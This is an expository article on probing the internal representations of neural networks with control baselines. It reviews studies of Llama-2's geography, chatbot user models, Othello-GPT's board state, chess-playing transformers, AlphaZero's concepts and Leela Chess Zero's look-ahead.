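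Garg tested the method on a task where both reference points, the floor and the ceiling, are known exactly. Small transformers read the results of several noisy studies and estimate the effect they have in common. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies from one study to the next, which isn't given in the input. Garg probed for the combined precision of the studies, then switched to data in which the individual studies were much noisier. The probe's R-squared fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data revealed less. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the gap between them that the probe recovered went from 78% to 82%. With conditional probing alone, the representation would have seemed to get worse, because the gain with linear probes dropped from 0.58 to 0.31.

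There is little headroom when the simple features nearly determine the property, which raises the floor, or when the full input barely reveals it, which lowers the ceiling. Headroom also varies between datasets that look alike. For scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, probes scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes covered nearly equal shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

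A researcher can make any network look impressive by choosing weak features for the floor, so Garg recommends declaring the floor before looking at the probe scores, or reporting a series of floors based on increasingly rich features. With real data, the floor is also only an estimate, because it is the best score from a fixed set of predictors and a better predictor might raise it.

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known studies of language models. Some claims about Othello boards and truth hold up well, but the results for claims about places and users are more mixed.

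### A map of places in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, including towns, lakes, bridges and schools. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and stored the activations at the name's last token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe then predicted latitude and longitude. Its weights $\hat{W}$ minimise

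$$\|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2$$

where $A$ contains the activations, $Y$ contains the coordinates, and the term with $\lambda$ discourages large weights.

For world places, linear probes reached an R-squared of 0.88 on the smallest model and 0.91 on the largest. Non-linear probes did only slightly better, at 0.90 and 0.93. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, so the information is present even when the prompt doesn't request it. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the same experiment on dates, using historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines.

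Names contain many clues, though. About a quarter of the world places originally included a state or province, and the researchers turned "Dallas County, Iowa" into "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation for the word "Iowa". The state was still in the input. Garg measured such clues without a language model, by counting every sequence of two to four characters in each name and training ordinary predictors on the counts, using the original split between training and test examples.

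| Names or titles | Floor from letter patterns | Probe score, 7B / 70B | Share recovered, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

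For world places and the largest model, the calculation is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77. Letter patterns alone explain 61% of the variation in where places are, which is two thirds of the raw score. Across the world and the United States, the probes recover 63 to 77% of the headroom between this baseline and the ceiling. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because nobody can estimate it here. These shares would be larger with a lower ceiling and smaller with a baseline that predicted more.

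For New York City, however, the floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, so the largest model's score lies inside it and the smallest model's lies below it. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did relatively best on this dataset, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. The scores don't support that suggestion. Place names in the city often include a borough or a number, and a larger model may just make better use of these clues.

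Even when a probe scores well above the baseline, the model may not contain a map. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility. Suppose the activations contain only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A linear probe could multiply each feature by the latitude of that country's centre and add up the results. It would assign every town the latitude of its country's centre and score well, but the geography would be in the probe's weights, learned from the labels.

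To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then had them predict the locations of places in that country. For each place, their error measure is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. When New York boroughs were left out, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result for countries weak evidence that the model has a geometry of its own, which seems fair because features for regions larger than a country could produce the same pattern.

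They also found individual neurons whose values track location or date. These neurons' weights come from next-word training, so the probe's labels can't have put the information there. In one test on dates, they set a single neuron to different values, and this changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. This is evidence that the model uses the information, which a control baseline can't provide.

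### Reading the user from the conversation

In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were right 94 to 98% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of the user.

The conversations were synthetic. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had played users with a given attribute, between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each one. Garg trained a classifier on nothing but the words and letter sequences in these conversations:

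| Attribute | Floor from the text | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Every probe score lies within the floor's confidence interval. Another set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the chatbot's replies, scored below the floor for all four attributes. The share recovered is not informative here because the headroom is only 2 to 8 points, so a one-point difference can change the share by as much as 50 percentage points.

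The clues come from what the simulated users write, since their turns alone give an equally high baseline. Some of these clues are specific to the model that generated the text. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those generated by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 76–90% for the three attributes with data from both models.

Llama-2-Chat may still have a model of its user. A person who read these conversations would also form a view of the speaker's age from the same words. But with these data, a probe can reveal almost nothing beyond the wording. A better test would use conversations in which the user's attributes are much harder to guess from word counts.

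## Board positions in models trained on lists of moves

It was hard to tell how much could be inferred from the wording of the synthetic conversations. This can be calculated for board games, because a list of moves completely determines the position. The ceiling is therefore exactly 1, and a short program can label any number of positions without error. The network receives only the names of squares, with no picture or description of the board.

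*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square and enclose an unbroken line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who has no such move passes. Discs never move or leave the board, but they can change colour many times.

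### Training, probing and editing Othello-GPT

The network, Othello-GPT, is an eight-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained a second version on championship games, of which they had about 140,000.

The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time on new games, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the team trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

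They then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with a best error rate of 20.4%, not much below the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7% on the trained network but never below 25.4% on the untrained one. The comparison with the untrained network tests whether the nonlinear probe might have worked out the flips by itself. The untrained network also passes on information about the moves, but the probe couldn't reconstruct the board from it. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is nonlinear.

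To find out whether the network uses this board, the researchers edited it. They picked a disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as the opposite colour. They then let the network continue and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. In one example, a single edit did not last because the next layer restored the original colour, so they repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards.

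Without edits, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board's legal moves, counting both missing and wrong squares. With edits, the average fell to 0.12. On 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The probe's labels covered only the contents of squares, so the link between an edited disc and a new set of legal moves must come from the network. The results on unreachable positions also make it unlikely that the network was recalling similar games from training.

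### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network, but instead of labelling discs black or white, they labelled each one "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with at most 75.0% with black and white.

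The network predicts Black's moves at odd steps and White's at even steps, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once it refers to one's own discs and the opponent's. Suppose the activations contain a number $s$ for each disc, +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise. Let $t$ be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc is then

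$$c = s \times t$$

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can read $s$ directly, but no weighted sum of $s$ and $t$ equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one.

The 75% score also makes sense, because a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%. This estimate uses the games that Garg later used for the reanalysis, in which about 46% of squares were empty.

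The linear encoding made editing much simpler because Nanda and colleagues could add a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer instead of making repeated small adjustments. Changing a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

Their results are consistent with the earlier ones, since both teams found the same board in the same network. But a study that used only linear probes and the more obvious labels would have found almost nothing.

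### What a flip adds

The moves make it easy to work out which squares are filled, because a square stays filled once a move names it. After the attention step of the first layer, Nanda and colleagues could already tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy. A disc's colour is harder to recover because later moves can flip it.

A two-move game shows the problem. In Li and colleagues' notation, letters are rows from the top and numbers are columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which encloses D5 between C5 and E5, so D5 turns black. White replies at C4, which encloses D4 between C4 and E4, so D4 turns white, and Black moves next.

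| Square | Colour when placed | Colour now | Label for the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | White | White | Yours |
| C5 | Black | Black | Mine |
| D4 | Black | White | Yours |
| D5 | White | Black | Mine |
| E4 | White | White | Yours |
| E5 | Black | Black | Mine |

Someone who tracked only which player placed each disc, ignoring flips, would get D4 and D5 wrong and the other 62 squares right, an accuracy of 97%. But they would do badly at the network's task. Black's legal moves are B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3. This person would think the legal moves were B4, C3, D6, E3 and F4, and only two of those five are legal.

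As flips accumulate during the game, placement predicts the board less accurately. Garg measured how well it still predicts the board by training predictors on features such as whether anyone had played on a square, which player it was and how many moves ago. None of these features simulates a flip. The best predictor classified about 80% of all squares correctly but only about 64% of the filled ones. The 80% figure is therefore the baseline for a probe, and accuracy above it reflects information about flips.

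| Probe | Floor | Accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear black-and-white probe scores below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear mine-and-yours probe closes nearly all of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. This result is stronger evidence than the scores for place names or user attributes, because the ceiling is known exactly and the floor accounts for the most obvious shortcut.

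The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, where nonlinear probes reached 98.3%. But a floor that included rough rules for guessing flips would be higher than 0.80 and reduce all three shares.

Nanda and colleagues also studied flips more directly, by training a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flips it found with the share of its detections that were right, was 97%. They then subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal if the disc had kept its colour. This edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, but it worked less completely than the edits to the colours themselves.

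### Other networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and confirmed the result. In an eight-layer network, linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy when pieces were labeled "mine" and "yours", and about 76% when they were labeled black and white. The relative labels plausibly come from the attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, because many heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is or only to the opponent's.

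The smallest networks contained information about the board that probes could decode but the networks did not use. A network with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes on one-layer networks recovered roughly 90% of the board. But editing the board in these networks did not change their moves in the expected way. The edits worked in networks with four layers. Even in the eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers had no effect, although probe accuracy there was close to its highest. The network had apparently finished using the board to choose its move by then.

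Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic dataset, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, compared with about 8% to 17% after training on two million games. Starting from a model pretrained on language often made the results worse, so the models did not need knowledge from ordinary text to learn the task. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, even with the full dataset.

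Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that did not depend on probes for individual squares. They looked for a linear map that turned one model's activations into another's for the same games, then measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's. On synthetic games, the average cosine similarity ranged from 73% to 97%, where 100% means that two vectors point in the same direction. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing studies provided.

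This comparison does not establish that the models share a representation of the board. They had trained on only 20,000 games, and between 24% and 38% of their moves on synthetic games were illegal. Two models could also have similar activations because both encode the move number and the last few moves. The study shows that many architectures can learn to make legal moves and that they process games in similar ways. The evidence for a shared board representation comes mainly from the probes and edits on Othello-GPT and on the networks of Hazineh and colleagues.

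The choice of training games also matters. The best nonlinear probes on the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games had an error rate of 9.4%. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) recount in *From States to Dynamics* that a network trained on such games mostly produces invalid games when a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones.

### Many narrow rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues concluded that the network probably relies on many local rules to work out the board from a list of moves, and a legal move from the board. For example, when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", as if the move had flipped a line of discs. The rule doesn't depend on the colours of those discs, so it sometimes applies when nothing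 on that line has flipped, and later layers have to correct the result.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues searched for such rules systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict when the neuron would be active. In layer 5, these trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R-squared above 0.7. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes a move on the first square legal.

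To test whether the network relies on these neurons, the researchers chose two patterns for each square, either of which would make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons for one of them. The probability of the move fell by an average of 0.057 in positions where only that pattern applied, and by 0.031 where only the other did. For the 48 squares outside the centre, switching off the neurons cut the probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the relevant positions, compared with 0.8% of the control positions. The neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but in most cases the network can still predict the move without them.

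All of this is consistent with the network having a world model. The definition used here requires only that a simple function of the activations yields the state of the board, and *MetaOthello* (2026) describes recent work as having converged on a similar definition. The rules in layer 5 take the board as their input. Singh and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the true board with the one that probes read from the network. When they removed the probe's directions for each square from the activations and trained a new linear probe, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, so there seems to be no second linear copy of the board at that layer. Unlike a lookup table, Othello-GPT uses one set of rules to build a board and another to read it.

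The narrow rules count against the more ambitious claim that the network has learned one compact procedure for flipping discs and applies it everywhere. But this architecture may be unable to use the obvious procedure, which is to replay the game move by move. Commenters on the 2024 post pointed out that this takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has eight layers. One of them added that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a network ran these checks in parallel, an observer could mistake them for unrelated rules.

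In the second half of the game, the network also seems to use a shortcut. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues found cases in which one layer had all the legal moves right before any layer had the whole board right. With few empty squares left, most of them surrounded by discs, simpler clues may be enough to identify the legal moves. However, editing the network's representation of the board in late positions reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses that representation late in the game.

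Rules that are only usually right would help explain the network's mistakes. The 0.01% error rate covers only its most likely move. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Some of this may come from passes, because the list of moves doesn't mark them. In Garg's test, 99.94% of top predictions were legal overall, but only 98.67% were legal after a pass. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move breaks. This is less surprising than finding the board, since training rewards the network for giving probability only to legal moves.

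### A chess model and the strength of its players

The board had been much harder to find in the version trained on championship games, so such representations might form only when a network sees millions of random games. Karvonen (2024) suspected instead that the championship dataset was too small. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, he trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million chess games between people from the website Lichess. These networks learned only to predict the next character of a game record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", whereas AlphaZero had the rules built in and trained to win.

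The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, with draws counting as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, none matched a game in the training data beyond the tenth turn.

Chess records omit information that the network needs. "Nf3" means a knight moved to f3, but the record doesn't normally state where it came from, so a reader has to know where the knights were. Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square with 13 possible answers (six kinds of piece for each side, plus an empty square), using separate probes for White's and Black's turns. On held-out games, the best probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network of the same size. The untrained network is a weaker comparison than Garg's floor for Othello. A rule that assigned each square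 the last piece recorded as moving there might do better than the untrained network, and would be a stricter test.

To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen found a piece it was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, leaving the game record unchanged. Across 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the network's moves after the edit were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% before the edit.

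Some of this improvement could have come from merely discouraging the network from moving that piece, because most other moves are legal whether or not the piece is there. But only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was gone, such as a queen moving onto the square the piece had occupied. The edits also had side effects, such as making the positions of other pawns less distinct in Karvonen's example.

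Unlike random games, human games also have players of differing strength, and knowing how strong they are helps to predict whether the next move will be a good one. Karvonen used the players' Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, as labels for another probe. At first it estimated White's rating between turns 25 and 35, with an average error of 150 points. However, most players in the dataset had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215 points.

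He then tried an easier task, separating players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained 16-layer network and 69.3% on the untrained one, so playing strength is clearly easier to read from the trained network. But the test leaves out everyone between 1550 and 2050, which includes most of the players, so the 90.5% is little evidence of how well the probe could rate a typical one. Unlike the board position, a player's rating isn't determined by the moves. A strong player can have a bad game, so even the best possible probe would score below 100%, by an unknown amount.

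The skill representation also affects how the network plays. Karvonen computed a skill vector by subtracting the average activation in 2,000 games by weaker players from the average in 2,000 games by stronger ones. Subtracting this vector from the larger network's activations cut its score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding the vector raised the score only to 72.3%.

Adding the skill direction had a much larger effect when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the network's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that after a series of random moves, the network predicts the kind of moves that weak players would make. In support of this explanation, the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. If he is right, the network scored only 16.7% because it was imitating weak players, and it can play much better than that from those positions.

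## Concepts and look-ahead in chess networks trained to win

Karvonen's networks had to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two chess programs trained to win, receive the board as input, so finding the pieces in their activations would show little. Researchers have instead probed these networks for information that must be worked out from the board, such as whether a king is in danger or which move will be best two turns from now.

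Both programs combine a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to decide which continuations to explore, and then picks a move. The network is trained on games that such a program plays against itself, and it learns to predict the search's preferred moves and the final result. DeepMind built AlphaZero and trained it without any human games.

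### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network had learned concepts that human players use without being taught them. They took many of their labels from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written formulas for king safety, threats, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and an overall score. They also defined 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

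The positions came from 100,000 human games. For each concept, the team trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and tested it on other positions. They repeated this at each of the network's 20 layers and for many copies of the network saved over its million training steps. The scores for each concept form a grid that shows where in the network and when in training the concept becomes decodable. The grid includes two controls, the raw input (layer zero) and the untrained network (step zero).

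R-squared for Stockfish's overall score was very low at first and began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 after the tenth layer. R-squared for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, in the same period that AlphaZero started to favour standard openings. A second training run produced similar grids. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, never became decodable. The penalty may be responsible, because there are usually more pawns to track than other pieces.

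The position determines all these concepts, so the ceiling is 1, but the floor is less certain. The probes could not recover the difference in piece counts from the input, even though they could recover each side's count. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which limits how much of the input a probe can use. The input baseline is therefore probably lower than the kind of floor Garg recommends, particularly for the overall score, which includes the value of the pieces. The overall score may also hardly count as emergent by Li and colleagues' criterion, because the network outputs its own estimate of the result, and any good evaluation should roughly agree with that estimate.

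The probe for checkmate threats provides better evidence. It predicts whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, which the network never has to output. The probe's accuracy rose throughout the trained network, so the network apparently computes some of the opponent's possible moves and their consequences before any search begins.

Probe accuracy for threats in general peaked at an early layer of the trained network and then dropped sharply. Later layers may have used this information and discarded it, or encoded it non-linearly. Either way, probing only the last layer would have missed it.

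McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate of the overall score was furthest from the true value. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position too highly, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because Stockfish searches further during exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network benefits from taking the capture into account.

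The authors caution that no value of R-squared marks the point at which a concept is definitely present, and that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Chess concepts are also hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. In the journal version, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) add that methods of this kind show correlation, not causation.

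### Searching for concepts without labels

Belinkov's objection that researchers must choose a property before they can probe for it applies to all of this work. If AlphaZero had learned something that no human player knows, Stockfish's formulas would not have revealed it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such knowledge by using AlphaZero's own choices instead of labels.

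They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something that the network had learned late in training. The search produces a preferred line of play for each position, along with lines that it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction $v$ in activation space. They looked for the vector that solves

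$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights favours vectors that use few units. (As written, a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint, so in practice the inequality needs a margin.) If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

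They tested the method on labelled concepts. At the layer they later used to discover concepts, the inequalities held in 99% of held-out comparisons for the presence of a particular piece, but in only 76% for Stockfish's concepts.

A vector found this way may describe only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They picked a version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

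Schut and colleagues then tested whether the remaining concepts were new. They recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and tried to reconstruct each concept vector from the main directions of variation in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters. "New" here means only that a concept fits the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from a sample of human games, so a strong player might still know the idea but seldom get to use it.

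### Four grandmasters

To find out whether people could learn the concepts, the team recruited four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first attempted four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

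The paper gives the results as percentages. These fit 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But all four saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no untaught group for comparison. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players could also have learned something more general, such as to expect an unusual answer. In one puzzle, most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other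 side of the board. The experiment with the grandmasters had no control for this kind of general learning, unlike the experiment with the student network.

The scoring may also have hidden some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the results "show an improvement". In the journal version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write that the results "suggest" one, which is about as strong a claim as 11 extra puzzles can support. The evidence that the vectors capture something useful comes mainly from the student network.

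### Looking ahead without a search

The probe for checkmate threats gave weak evidence that a network can do some calculation by itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its search and used only the network that proposes moves, a 15-layer transformer. The network processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a word, so every square has its own activation at every layer.

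Jenner and colleagues needed positions that are hard to solve without calculation. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not. The smaller network had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less, and the opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious. In one of these puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

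Their probe predicts where the third move will land. It takes the square $t_1$ where the first move lands, which Leela's output reveals, and scores every square $y$ as a possible landing square $t_3$ for the third:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations of the two squares, and the probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of held-out puzzles, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. This result is more convincing because the team chose puzzles whose third move the smaller network could not find, even when given the position where that move is played. But the team used only puzzles that Leela had solved and in which the reply was easy to foresee, so the 92% does not measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

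The probe could have succeeded even if Leela had not connected h4 with the knight move, since h4 might simply be an attractive square for a rook. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board, such as removing a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activation of a single square with its activation from the altered board. At layer 10, doing this to the third move's landing square reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, reduced the log-odds by an average of only 0.55.

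The team also found that one attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking this single connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular type of piece. When a rook, knight or bishop made the third move, the team blocked the information that the heads for that piece carry away from the landing square. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to compute what the piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

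These effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The two squares are the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, mostly because the solver sacrifices a piece, but in only 47% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied this question using about 600 puzzles in which Leela split its probability between two first moves. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it compares the two.

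Cruz also extended the probes to the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's third and fourth turns. Accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was only slightly better than on a random network. Replacing the activation of the seventh move's landing square had a small effect on Leela's choice, so Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The probes could also find the opponent's replies, although intervening on the squares of those replies had little direct effect. The same attention head carried information back from later moves when the landing squares followed a similar pattern. Cruz regards this as a general mechanism but leaves open whether it is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

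### Winning moves that Leela finds and does not play

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied ones it failed to solve. They applied the network's output stage to the activations of each layer in turn, to see which move it would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the full network chose a different move. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using almost the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved.

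An intermediate layer could rank the right move first by chance, since earlier layers tend to favour captures and checks, and more than three quarters of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture or check. To test for this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments. Probes found the third move's landing square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones, and the interventions produced the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. They also tested forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and still had the winning move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Blocking the one connection in layer 12 cost the winning move its first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, which suggests that in at least those cases its lead depended on information from a future square.

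Leela usually replaces the winning move with a safer one. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Across layers, the preferred moves shift from attacking the opponent's king towards protecting Leela's own. To test whether this shift causes the failures, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

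The change that produced the 71.7% also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than uncover moves that were already there. The 71.7% therefore does not measure how often caution suppressed a finished calculation. Puzzles also reward aggression more than ordinary games do. Although most of the winning moves disappear in the last layer, that layer improves Leela's play overall, raising its rating from 1670 to 2268 in a tournament between layers.

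The training objective doesn't explain these errors either. The researchers ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that generates Leela's training targets, and it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of the weight. Leela's training probably never included these positions, and the network applied a preference that works well in most games to positions where that preference forfeits the win.

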